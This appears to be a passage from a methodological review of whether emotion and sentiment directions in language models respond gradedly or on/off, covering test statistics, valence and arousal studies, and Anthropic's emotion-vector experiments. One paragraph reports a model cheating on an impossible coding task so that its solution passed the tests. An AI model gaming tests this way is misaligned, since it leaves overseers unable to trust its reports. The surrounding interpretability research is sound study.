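This works even when the ratings have no distinct levels, but narrowing the range of intensities lowers any correlation. For the gradient with steps of 0.95, rho is 0.81 across all five levels, 0.62 within levels 3 to 5, and 0.43 within levels 1 and 2. A lower correlation within classes is therefore normal for a graded response, while a drop to zero suggests an on/off one.

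The projection may also switch at a different level from the one at which people start to call the concept present. Suppose people say that fear is absent at level 1 and present from level 2, while the projection switches between levels 2 and 3. The correlation among the "present" texts is then 0.77 for the perfect switch and 0.58 for the noisy one. Both correlations look like evidence of a gradient, and only comparing neighbouring levels shows that a single step produces them.

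### Fitting curves and looking for two humps

A researcher can also fit a straight line, a step and an S-shaped curve, and see which describes the projections best. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, uses a sigmoid with four parameters:

$$f(x) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{1 + e^{-\beta (x - x_0)}}$$

Here $x_0$ is the midpoint and $\beta$ the steepness. The curve goes from 10% to 90% of its rise over $4.39/\beta$ units of $x$. If $x$ is intensity, this width is more informative than which type of curve fits best, since a shallow sigmoid is almost a straight line and a very steep one is almost a step. In Rahbar, $x is the network layer and the curve shows a probe's accuracy, but the same method can be used with intensity as $x$.

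Rahbar compares the fits by AICc, a score that penalises extra parameters, and treats the sigmoid as compatible with a true step unless the step's score is better by at least 4 points. Five level averages are too few for this comparison. AICc's small-sample correction divides by $n - k - 1$, where $n$ is the number of points and $k$ the number of parameters, so five points and four parameters give a division by zero. Fitting individual texts avoids this, but a steep sigmoid and a step still make the same predictions at five levels, so continuous ratings are much better for distinguishing them.

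A deeper problem with fitting averages is that different texts may switch on at different levels. Suppose that 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the texts are "on" at levels 1 to 5. The averages then lie exactly on a straight line, the AUC between each pair of neighbouring levels is about 0.63, and rho is 0.71, even though no text ever gets an intermediate projection.

van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, examined this problem for a test that neuroscientists use to ask whether brain responses to faint sounds are graded or all-or-none. To see what would happen if someone applied the test to a language model, van Rooyen simulated 12,000 datasets with graded responses and 600 with two states. The steepness of a curve fitted to the averages was no help: across the simulated settings, its median ranged from 0.68 to 1.67 for graded data and from 1.36 to 1.61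 for two-state data.

Telling the two apart requires the distribution of individual projections, where an on/off response should produce two humps. But if a dataset contains mostly neutral and extreme texts, even a perfectly graded projection will have two humps, because the inputs do. A histogram with equal numbers of texts from every intensity level avoids this and can reveal a switch that all texts share. If the switching point varies from text to text, the histogram should instead cover a single middle level, where some texts will be on and others off.

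Hartigan's dip test measures how far data are from having a single peak. *Z-Dip* (2025) describes the statistic as the smallest distance between the data's cumulative distribution and that of any single-peaked distribution. The test rarely gives false positives, but it often misses real humps. In van Rooyen's simulations, it detected two humps in none of the 12,000 graded datasets and in only 18 of the 600 two-state ones. Part of the reason is that two equally large normal humps merge into one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The test is also less sensitive when one hump is much smaller than the other. In one such case in *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (2026), the dip test gave a p-value of 0.234, while Silverman's test, which measures how much smoothing it takes to merge the humps, gave one below 0.002.

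The popular alternative is to fit one bell curve and then two, and check whether two fit well enough to justify the extra parameters. This method found two components in 412 of the two-state datasets, but also in 5,577 of the graded ones. The false positives occurred when the simulated items differed from one another or the noise was skewed. The scenes in a set like the fear texts surely differ from one another too, so the method is risky there.

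van Rooyen's own procedure allows for such differences and compares graded and two-state models by how well they predict items left out of the fit. It made no false alarms and detected 599 of the 600 two-state datasets. Those are favourable conditions, since the data came from the same families of models that the procedure fits, and the two-state cases were easy. Its confidence intervals were also too narrow in half of the graded settings. The approach is still worth copying: simulate a switch and a gradient with the planned number of texts, and check that the chosen test can tell them apart.

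### Pooling groups inflates correlation

Pooling groups can raise a correlation. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT which of two US senators was more conservative, for all 5,151 pairs, and turned the answers into a scale. The scale's correlation with a standard measure of ideology based on votes was 0.967 across all senators, but 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. The scale uses the model's answers, not its activations, but pooling can affect correlations with activations in the same way.

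Much of the 0.967 comes from the gap between the parties. Suppose two equally large groups have the same correlation $r_w$ within them, and their averages are $D$ within-group standard deviations apart on both measures. The overall correlation is then

$$r = \frac{r_w + D^2/4}{1 + D^2/4}$$

If two groups are four standard deviations apart and there is no correlation within either, the overall correlation is 0.8. A scale could therefore do well by reflecting only each senator's party. Wu and colleagues' scale clearly reflects more than party, but it places Mitch McConnell as the second most conservative senator, while he ranks 38th by votes. (They argue that the scale also reflects public reputation, so the votes aren't necessarily right.) The general term for an overall association that is stronger than in every subgroup is the amalgamation paradox (*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox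 from Multidimensional Data*, 2025).

If most of the frightening texts in a dataset come from horror fiction and most of the calm ones from travel guides, a direction that only separates the two genres will correlate with fear across the whole set, even if it doesn't track fear within either one. Researchers should therefore report correlations within each genre, source and template as well as overall.

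### Noisy ratings set a ceiling

Even a perfect projection can't correlate perfectly with noisy ratings. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that error-free measurements would have, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. Running the same text through the same model again gives the same projection, so $R_y$ is about 1 and the ceiling is $\sqrt{R_x}$. (The formula is for Pearson's r, but works roughly for rho.)

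Valence ratings in EmoBank have an agreement of 0.34, so the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.72 for the mean of five ratings. That puts the ceiling on the observed correlation near 0.85, and an observed correlation of 0.60 would correspond to a true one of about 0.71. The ceiling for arousal is about 0.79. But some sentences have fewer than five ratings because Buechel and Hahn removed about 10% of the ratings as probably fraudulent and kept any sentence with at least two left. The valence ceiling would be 0.71 for sentences with only two ratings each.

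Using more raters raises the ceiling considerably. *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments* (2026) collected about 120 ratings per photograph and found split-half reliabilities of 0.975 for valence and 0.937 for arousal. These allow correlations of up to about 0.99 and 0.97. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) shows how to present a result with its ceiling. The best model's ratings of words on 14 dimensions of meaning had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated human ceiling of about 0.89.

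Dividing the correlation by the ceiling doesn't show whether a response is graded or on/off, since it scales up the correlation in either case. It also can't remove errors that the raters and the model share. For example, if exclamation marks affect ratings and projections in the same way, the correlation goes up.

Noisy ratings can make a switch look graded. Some texts whose true intensity is just above the switch point are rated below it, and vice versa, so the proportion of "on" texts rises smoothly with the rating. Suppose true intensity and rating errors both follow normal distributions, the projection is a perfect switch at the median, and a researcher sorts the texts into fifths by rating. With error-free ratings, the AUCs between neighbouring fifths would be 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.50, because the switch falls inside the middle fifth. With a reliability of 0.72, they would be 0.59,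 0.65, 0.65 and 0.59, which looks like a slightly uneven gradient. A histogram of the projections would still show two separate values, because it doesn't use the ratings.

### What a study should report

A study that claims a graded response should report the AUC and average rise for each neighbouring pair of levels, the number of texts at each level, the correlations within classes and groups, and the ceiling. A scatter plot with one point per text is easy to make and often shows more quickly than a test whether the response is graded or on/off.

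The texts used to compute these statistics should be separate from those used to build the direction and choose the layer and pooling method, with all versions of a scene kept in the same set. With 50 texts, an unrelated projection typically has a rho about 0.14 away from zero, and picking the best of 30 layers can produce one large enough to look like a real relationship. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared directions for four states, such as happy against sad, with the model's own numerical ratings of its state. They chose each layer by how well it separated the two poles in 40 held-out texts, so the ratings did not influence the choice.

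Every figure needs a confidence interval, usually from a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the data. Each resample should consist of whole scenes, since five versions of one scene aren't independent observations. Martorell and Bianchi resampled conversation topics for the same reason. To compare two directions, one can compute both AUCs on each resample and take the difference. Kumaran used this method to compare how well one confidence score predicted two outcomes.

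Comparing a concept direction with random directions shows how much of the result any direction would produce. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that random directions had AUCs near 0.5 at every layer of six models, while its direction for telling evaluations from ordinary use reached 0.7 or more. A researcher who picks the best layer for the real direction should do the same for each random one.

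Random directions are a weak control, however, because in a space of several thousand dimensions nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the concept direction and to most of what varies between texts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested two harder controls for steering that also make sense for projections. One draws random directions from the few dimensions in which activations vary most. The other rebuilds the concept direction after swapping the two poles in a random selection of the matched pairs. None of 320 plain random directions matched the concept direction's average effect, but four of 320 directions rebuilt from swapped pairs did. Those four pointed mostly the same way as the original, with cosines above 0.8, so a study that uses swapped pairs should also report how closely the rebuilt directions align with the original.

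Directions for other concepts are an even more targeted control. In Martorell and Bianchi's experiment, the model's rating of a state was most strongly associated with that state's own direction in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept. For the fear texts, the obvious directions to compare are those for anger, sadness and general arousal. The projection onto "fear" should track the fear ratings more closely than the projection onto any of these.

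## Do projections agree with human ratings of sentiment and arousal?

Sentiment is a good first test because people have already rated several large sets of texts for it. Projections often correlate at around 0.7 with human ratings of valence, which run from unpleasant to pleasant. For arousal, the correlations range from near zero to 0.83, depending on the texts and how researchers build the direction.

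### One sentiment direction, tested on two classes

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, that language models have a sentiment direction. They filled a template for one-line film reviews with positive or negative words and recorded the activations at the adjective. They then used five methods to find a direction, including difference in means, the weights of a probe, and the line between two clusters found without labels. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them.

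The tests by Tigges and colleagues gave much less evidence about the degree of sentiment. In one test, they used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has human sentiment labels for every phrase in 10,662 one-sentence film reviews. They reduced these labels to positive and negative, and kept only phrases that the model already classified correctly.

In another test, the researchers sorted tokens from web text into 20 bins spanning the full range of projections and had GPT-4 label a sample from each bin as positive, neutral or negative. Negative words dominated one end and positive words the other, with a wide neutral area in between. The researchers took the lack of a gradual shift from negative to positive as a sign of superposition, in which features share dimensions and interfere with each other, so that neutral words get small projections by accident. But with only three labels, "decent"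 and "superb" would both count as positive, so the test couldn't show whether "superb" projects higher.

### Concept vector projection

*Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2025) compared projections with continuous human ratings. Literary scholars plot how sentiment rises and falls through a novel, and for that they need scores with more than three values. The paper used difference in means, under the name "concept vector projection", to build a sentiment direction from 204 sentences rated 7 or higher and 168 rated 3 or lower, all from the literary dataset Fiction4. Projections of the remaining Fiction4 sentences had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings, compared with about 0.50 for two popular sentiment dictionaries and 0.60 for the best existing classifier. On EmoBank, which was not used to build the direction,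 the correlation was 0.67.

In the 2026 follow-up, Lyngbaek and colleagues defined the poles relative to each dataset. A sentence was positive if its rating was at least one standard deviation above the dataset's mean, negative if it was at least one below, and neutral otherwise. This let them build a comparable direction from each of three datasets and test it on the other two:

| Tested on | Direction from Fiction4 | Direction from EmoBank | Direction from Facebook |
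|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction4 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| EmoBank | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Facebook posts | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

A direction built partly from nineteenth-century Danish hymns ranks Facebook posts almost as well as one built from Facebook posts. The diagonal figures were calculated on data that includes the sentences used to define the poles, but this hardly matters for valence, since held-out sentences gave 0.66, 0.71 and 0.70. Differences between genres don't explain the result either. The Fiction4 direction reached 0.64 within Hemingway's prose and 0.72 within Plath's poetry, and the EmoBank direction ranged from 0.58 within travel guides to 0.71 within letters.

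The main limitation is that these correlations may not carry over to the activations of a chat model. Both papers use a sentence-embedding model with 278 million parameters, which doesn't write text but turns each sentence into a single vector by averaging over its tokens. Its developers trained it to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, which might arrange sentiment more neatly than training to predict the next token does.

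### Why neutral sentences lie off the axis

If sentiment were perfectly linear, the average neutral sentence would lie on the straight line between the average negative and the average positive one. Lyngbaek and colleagues checked this in Fiction4. Let $\mu_-$, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_+$ be the three averages and $\hat{d}$ the unit direction from negative to positive. They split the step from negative to neutral into a part along the direction and a remainder at a right angle to it:

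$$k = (\mu_0 - \mu_-) \cdot \hat{d}, \qquad n = (\mu_0 - \mu_-) - k\,\hat{d}$$

Because $n$ was not zero, the three averages form a triangle instead of lying on a straight line, and the cloud of sentences is curved.

Suppose the negative average is at (0, 0), the neutral one at (2, 1) and the positive one at (4, 0). Then $k$ is 2 and $n$ is (0, 1). The steps from negative to neutral and from neutral to positive each have a cosine of 0.89 with the main direction, but only 0.60 with each other. In the real data, too, each of these steps was closer in direction to the full step from negative to positive than to the other step.

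The bend doesn't change the order of the projections, because projecting onto $\hat{d}$ discards $n$, so neutral sentences still land between the two extremes. Negative and positive sentences are both at one end of $n$ and neutral ones are at the other, so $n$ separates sentences with strong sentiment from those with little. Tigges and colleagues also mention finding a direction for "valenced words" in general, alongside the one that separates positive from negative.

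This second dimension might be related to arousal. In EmoBank, Lyngbaek and colleagues found that arousal rises with distance from the average valence, in both the human ratings and the projected scores. But they didn't test whether projections onto $n$ predict arousal. The bend could also come from subject matter, if neutral sentences are more often plain description.

### What a correlation of 0.7 rules out

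A valence scale measures both whether a text is positive or negative and how strongly. As the last section showed, a projection that only distinguishes positive from negative texts can reach a rank correlation of 0.75 with error-free ratings, which is higher than any of the figures above.

Real ratings contain errors, which lower the switch's correlation too. If true valence and rating errors follow normal distributions and the averaged ratings have reliability $R$, it becomes

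$$\rho = \frac{3}{\pi} \arcsin \sqrt{\frac{R}{2}}$$

This gives about 0.66 for Fiction4, 0.67 for the Facebook posts, and, for EmoBank, 0.61 if each average comes from five ratings or 0.67 if it comes from ten. The observed correlations on held-out sentences were 0.66, 0.70 and 0.71 respectively, barely higher than a perfect detector of positive versus negative would achieve.

The sentiment classifier in the same papers shows that this is a practical problem. It outputs a label and a confidence. Lyngbaek and colleagues converted these into a score by counting 67% confidence in "positive" as +0.67, 67% confidence in "negative" as −0.67, and "neutral" as 0. The scores cluster at 0 and near −1 and +1. Yet on the Facebook posts, their rank correlation with the ratings was 0.74, higher than that of any of the three concept directions.

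The shape of the distribution is better evidence for a graded response. In the 2025 paper, the projections of Fiction4 sentences form a single bell-shaped hump. A two-state response can also produce one hump, but only if the states are close enough for noise to blur them together, which lowers the correlation with human ratings. If the noise is normal and equal in both states, a two-state response with a single hump can reach a rank correlation of at most about 0.67 with perfect ratings, and about 0.58 with ratings as noisy as Fiction4's. The projections reached 0.66, so a simple switch between positive and negative is unlikely.

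These results don't rule out a projection that only separates negative, neutral and positive sentences. If each class had its own typical projection, with noise around it, the scores could still have a single peak and correlate with human ratings at 0.66. Such a projection would be higher for a neutral sentence than for a negative one, but it wouldn't distinguish a mild complaint from a furious one.

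### Valence in language models

Other researchers have tested models that do predict text. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, and GoEmotions, a large collection of short texts labeled with 27 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's last-token activations over the texts with that label and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They also asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal from −1 to 1.

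The next step was to find the directions along which the 27 emotions line up with those ratings. They used principal component analysis to find the few directions $U$ in which the emotions differ most, recorded each emotion's position $Z$ along them, and fitted the ratings $y$ by ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights:

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \lVert Z\beta - y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2, \qquad w = U\hat{\beta}$$

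The vector $w$, scaled to length one, is the valence or arousal direction. The first principal component alone correlated with the valence ratings at up to 0.89. No single component correlated with the arousal ratings above 0.54, but combining several raised the correlation to 0.87. These figures measure fit to the same 27 emotions, so they are weak evidence about new texts.

Across 44,728 words from the NRC VAD lexicon, projections of the single words correlated with human ratings at $r = 0.71$ for valence and only 0.23 for arousal, each at its best layer. Noise in the ratings can't explain the gap, because the lexicon's ratings are highly reliable on both scales.

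Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, used even less material. They wrote nine very short stories, one for each of eight emotions and one neutral, and had a model paraphrase each one 50 times. They then averaged the activations for each story to get nine points. Without using any ratings, they defined the valence direction as the line along which those points differ most, with joy at the positive end.

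They repeated this in 14 language models and projected written descriptions of 28 film clips onto each direction. For seven of the models, including all six sizes of Qwen3, the projections correlated above 0.85 with the average valence ratings of 123 viewers. The correlations were between 0.65 and 0.83 for four other models and below 0.3 for three older, smaller ones. Size made almost no difference within Qwen3, where the correlations were 0.93 to 0.94 for models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

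A correlation of 0.94 sounds like an excellent measure of degree, but the clips come from nine emotion categories, with only three or four clips in each. Putting anger below joy is enough to get most of the way there. On EmoBank's ordinary sentences, the nine-story direction from Qwen3-4B managed only 0.49, well short of the embedding model's 0.70. (The "saturation" in the paper's subtitle has nothing to do with projections flattening out at high intensity. It refers to training classifiers on brain recordings, where pushing a good classifier further towards the valence direction didn't improve it.)

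*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, November 2026) used GoEmotions and eight emotion directions in two small Qwen2.5 models. A probe trained on the eight projections distinguished positive from negative tweets with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger one, compared with 91.7% and 93.5% for probes on the full activations. The study didn't compare the projections with graded ratings.

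At the chosen layers, one component accounted for more than 99% of the variation among neutral texts, and the raw emotion directions contained some of it, which affects any single projection onto them. Removing the components common in neutral text raised the average AUC for detecting individual emotions from about 0.61 to 0.89. In the smaller model, it also raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.72 between the valence direction, built from the emotions, and a direction built from labelled tweets. The probe's accuracy didn't improve, probably because it can weight its eight projections so that the shared component cancels out. This isn't possible with a single raw projection, so its relationship with intensity might look weak only because the shared component obscures it.

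### Why arousal is harder

Sun and colleagues attribute their low figure for arousal to missing context. They think arousal depends on the situation, which isn't clear from an isolated word, while valence is a more stable part of a word's meaning. "Run", for example, could describe a morning jog or an escape from a fire.

The evidence for this is mixed. On held-out Facebook posts, which provide context, Lyngbaek and colleagues got a rank correlation of 0.65 for arousal, close to their 0.70 for valence. EmoBank's sentences also provide context, but the correlation for arousal was only 0.36. EmoBank's arousal ratings are noisier, which explains part of the difference. Dividing each correlation by the ceiling that rating noise imposes (about 0.79 for EmoBank and 0.95 for Facebook) gives 0.46 for EmoBank and 0.68 for Facebook, so a sizeable gap remains.

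Punctuation may explain much of the rest. Exclamation marks correlate with arousal at 0.77 in the Facebook posts, so a direction that registered only exclamation marks could do as well as the concept direction or better. The 0.65 is therefore weak evidence that context is what was missing. Testing the Facebook direction on posts without exclamation marks would help settle this.

A more basic objection is that the people who rated the lexicon also saw isolated words. Their arousal ratings were almost as reliable as their valence ratings, so words have a stable level of arousal even without context, as when "explosion" is more exciting than "pillow".

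*Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher correlations for isolated words. It built a difference-in-means direction for arousal from the 50 highest-arousal and 50 lowest-arousal words in the NRC lexicon, and one for valence in the same way. Across six language models, the rank correlation between projections and human ratings on held-out words was 0.76 to 0.84 for valence and 0.65 to 0.83 for arousal.

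| Study | Items | Direction built from | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyngbaek and colleagues | Facebook posts | Rated posts | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Lyngbaek and colleagues | EmoBank sentences | Rated sentences | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Radwan and colleagues | EmoBank sentences | Nine stories | 0.49 | 0.01–0.06 |
| Radwan and colleagues | Words from another lexicon | Nine stories | 0.70 | 0.18 at most |
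| Sun and colleagues | 44,728 words | 27 emotions | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Liu and colleagues | 300 words | 100 extreme words | 0.76–0.84 | 0.65–0.83 |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. Liu and colleagues tested only 300 words, grouped by the dimension on which each word stands out most. That probably favours words with extreme ratings, which are easier to rank. Their scores also come from the table of fixed vectors, one per token, that the model uses to choose its next token, rather than from activations. Like static word embeddings, these vectors don't change with context, so the result shows that the model's vocabulary has an arousal direction, but not that activations vary along it.

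For valence, they did check activations in context, using 200 pairs in which the same positive quotation followed either good news, making it sincere, or bad news, making it sarcastic. In the smallest model, the sarcastic version scored 0.19 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. This shows that context affects the valence projection, but they had no graded ratings to compare the size of the drop with.

Even with these caveats, the study suggests that the choice of poles matters at least as much as context. The arousal direction in Sun and colleagues is based on 27 emotion words, and the model gave only two of them, "sadness" and "disappointment", an arousal below zero. The regression therefore had few calm words to fit, and little basis for separating "serene" or "drowsy" from "furious", whereas half the pole words in *Emo-H2A* come from the calm end of the scale.

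Radwan and colleagues rewrote their nine stories around high and low arousal and still got almost no correlation with EmoBank's arousal ratings, so the choice of poles can't fully explain the poor result. They suggest that arousal in text is spread over several dimensions or encoded non-linearly. Their method may also be at fault. It takes whichever direction separates the stories most, and if the stories also differ in valence, that direction could be mostly valence. However, the same method worked well with nine pictures and a vision model, reaching correlations of 0.80 for arousal and 0.87 for valence.

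Arousal is also harder to capture with a linear direction than valence, because ecstatic and terrified texts are at opposite ends of the valence scale but should both be high in arousal. When Sun and colleagues steered the model along the valence direction, its output became more aroused whether they steered toward positive or negative valence. A good arousal direction has to put both extremes on the same side, which the off-axis dimension in the banana roughly does.

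A direct test would be to build an arousal direction from Llama's activations for words with extreme arousal ratings and project the rest of the 44,728 words onto it. If the correlation rose from 0.23 to about 0.65, the original direction was the problem. If it stayed low, the arousal information in the fixed vectors may not reach the activations in a form that a single direction can capture.

### Mild against strong within one polarity

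None of these studies reports a correlation among only negative texts or only positive texts, which would be the most direct evidence on intensity. The valence figures in this section all cover positive and negative texts together, so the difference between the two groups contributes to every figure.

A few strong items can account for much of a correlation. Radwan and colleagues correlated the projections of the 28 clip descriptions with viewers' brain activity and found a correlation of 0.48 at the best electrode and frequency band. The correlation was 0.87 among the nine clips meant to evoke anger, amusement or tenderness, and −0.02 among the other 19. Although these correlations are with brain activity, the same thing could happen with ratings.

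EmoBank would be a good dataset for testing this because its ratings are public and about 5,000 sentences fall in each half of the valence scale. If the overall correlation is 0.70, a graded projection should have a correlation of about 0.5 within the negative half, lower because the range is narrower. A projection that only separates positive from negative sentences, with some noise, would have a correlation of about 0.26 there. It would be above zero because rating errors put some mildly positive sentences in the negative half. With 5,000 sentences, these two correlations are easy to tell apart.

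A projection that only separated negative, neutral and positive texts would still agree well with ratings in the negative half, because many sentences there are close to neutral. Ruling this out requires comparing only texts that raters agree are negative, such as "the service was a bit slow" and "the worst night of my life", and checking whether the more negative one projects lower.

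## Does an emotion direction respond to how serious a situation is?

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) tested for a graded response in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's chat models, by changing only a number to make a situation more serious. When a user reported a larger dose of a painkiller, the model's activations aligned more closely with a fear direction. This suggests a graded response, but the evidence comes from a handful of prompts.

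### How Anthropic built the directions

The study covers 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each one, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels the emotion but the text never names it. The researchers ran the 205,200 stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If $\mu_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, its direction is

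$$d_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171} \sum_{k=1}^{171} \mu_k$$

The second pole is therefore the average of all the emotions. The "afraid" direction separates fear from other feelings more than from unemotional prose, and a reading of zero doesn't mean a text contains no fear.

The directions also picked up some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on neutral conversations, took the principal components $u_i$ that explained half of the variance there, and subtracted them:

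$$d_e' = d_e - \sum_i (d_e \cdot u_i)\, u_i$$

This made the readings less jumpy from token to token, though the main findings also held without it.

None of these steps depends on how intense the emotion is. A story about a nervous flyer and one about a man trapped in a burning car could both serve as examples of "afraid". The list also has separate entries for "nervous", "afraid" and "terrified", so the model could represent mild and severe fear by different directions instead of by different distances along one direction. In that case, the projection onto the "nervous" direction might rise and then fall as a situation got worse.

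### Changing only the number

The researchers' main example is the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", where X ranges from a safe dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) to a dangerous one. They read the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Hong (2026) repeated the experiment on another model and, in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, counts six such templates, each with curves for "afraid", "calm", "happy" and "sad". Another template varies how many hours the user has gone without food or drink.

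Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the Tylenol curves in words. As the dose becomes life-threatening, "afraid" activates "increasingly strongly" and "calm" declines. This wording could describe either a steady climb or a flat stretch followed by a steep rise. Hong reports that "afraid" also rises with the number of hours without food.

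Sofroniew and colleagues wanted to show that the directions respond to a prompt's meaning and not just its wording, and the templates are good evidence for that. They are much weaker evidence of a graded response, because the study reports no rank correlations for the curves and no human ratings of how frightening each version is.

The readings are also small, with cosines from about −0.08 to 0.08 across the six templates. Squaring a cosine gives the share of the activation's squared length that lies along the direction, which is about 0.6% for a cosine of 0.08. A small share is partly to be expected, because an activation has to carry everything the model needs to continue the text. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude with a given activation. A reading of 0.08 is about five times that, although a random direction is a low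 bar.

It is more important to compare the effect of changing the dose with the effect of rewording the scenario. If replacing "back pain" with "a headache" moves the projection by 0.03, a rise of 0.03 between two doses is weak evidence that the direction responds to seriousness. With only one wording per scenario, we can't tell how much rewording alone moves the projection.

### Should fear rise in step with the dose?

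Danger doesn't rise evenly with the dose. The usual limits for a healthy adult are 1,000 mg at a time and 4,000 mg a day, so doses of 500 mg and 1,000 mg are equally unremarkable, while 8,000 mg at once is an emergency. A fear reading that rose by the same amount with every milligram would therefore be wrong. A curve that stayed flat up to some dose and then jumped might look like an on/off response, but the reading could still be tracking how dangerous the dose is.

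Two separate relationships produce the curve. Let $g(X)$ be the danger of dose $X$, and let $f$ turn danger into a reading $p$:

$$p = f(g(X))$$

Whether the response is graded depends on $f$, but the experiment shows only $f$ combined with how danger changes with dose. If danger jumps at a toxic dose, the reading should jump there too, and this wouldn't count against the direction. It would be a problem if the reading jumped where danger rose gradually, or stayed flat where danger kept rising.

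To recover $f$, people have to rate the danger at each dose. In this invented example, three directions all give higher readings at 8,000 mg than at 500 mg:

| Dose | Rated danger (0–10) | Tracks danger | On/off | Tracks the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mg | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 mg | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 mg | 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 mg | 5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
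| 8,000 mg | 8 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The direction that tracks the number rather than the danger has the highest rank correlation with the dose, at 1.00, followed by the graded direction at 0.97 and the on/off direction at 0.87. When danger ratings replace the dose, the graded direction has the highest correlation, at 1.00, but the number-tracking direction still gets 0.97.

Testing a second substance would better separate the effect of danger from the effect of the number. "I just took {X} mg of vitamin C" can use the same numbers, but even the top dose mostly risks an upset stomach. The projection should therefore hardly change if the direction tracks danger, but rise as before if it tracks the number. Templates in which danger grows more evenly, such as hours without water, would also make a jump in $f$ easier to see.

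### Danger, or the tone of the reply?

Another experiment in the study compares just two doses of Tylenol. A cheerful user reports taking 1,000 or 8,000 mg, says the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" reading is about the same for both doses in early layers but higher for 8,000 mg in later layers, presumably because the model has by then combined the number with the drug. The user feels great in both versions, so the reading can't simply reflect the user's mood.

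It may reflect the reply, though. The gap between the two doses is largest at the colon before the model answers, and Sofroniew and colleagues have good evidence that readings there predict the emotion in the reply. They wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a fitting reply would express. Readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average reading over the model's reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

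This makes any curve harder to interpret. At 1,000 mg the model might plan a calm answer about back pain, and at 8,000 mg an urgent one about calling poison control. If it has only those two kinds of reply, the reading at the colon could jump even if earlier tokens represent danger by degrees. The reading could also climb smoothly because the urgent reply becomes steadily more likely, in which case it would measure the probability of that reply rather than the degree of danger. Plotting the same curve at the end of the user's message, and again over the reply, would help distinguish these cases.

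A less controlled example comes from a coding task with requirements that no honest solution could meet. Anthropic found that the reading for "desperate" started low, rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat passed the tests. Repeated failures naturally increase the pressure, and the fall at the end shows that the reading didn't just grow with the length of the text. But the model also wrote different things at each stage, so the rise could come from what it wrote about its failures.

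### Repeating the test on Llama

Hong rebuilt the procedure for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller model with public weights, using the same number of emotions, topics and stories. Each of the six templates again had four emotions, giving 24 curves. For each curve, Hong computed the rank correlation between the number in the prompt and the reading, and checked whether its sign was as expected.

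The correlation had the expected sign for 19 of the 24 curves, and it was above 0.7 in absolute value for 20. So at least 15 curves had a strong correlation in the expected direction, and at least one had a strong correlation in the wrong direction.

These results support the claim that the trends aren't unique to Claude, but a threshold of 0.7 doesn't exclude on/off responses. With five values, a purely on/off response has a rank correlation of at least 0.71 wherever the jump comes, though noise would lower it. Hong's blog post *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* gives the range of Tylenol doses as 500 to 8,000 mg.

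The signs don't guard against a direction that merely follows the size of the number unless a larger number is good news in some of the templates. The 24 curves also aren't independent tests. "Afraid" and "calm" are near-opposites, so when one rises the other will usually fall.

Hong chose this model after it did best overall in a smaller trial of several Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, so the others might have given weaker results. Hong labels the readings as cosines, but they run from −1.5 to 2.0, and a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. Hong attributes the difference in scale from Claude's readings to Llama's larger activations, but an activation's length doesn't affect a cosine. The readings are probably projections, so their sizes can't be compared with Claude's.

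In the Llama reproduction, projections onto the emotion directions mostly followed the expected trends, but steering with those directions didn't have the expected effect. Pushing Claude's activations along positive emotion directions made it like the described activities more. In Llama, the average effect had the opposite sign for most emotions, and only 3 of 35 directions shifted preferences the expected way. Hong thinks steering toward positive emotions made Llama reject unsafe activities so strongly that the average fell.

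### Other replications

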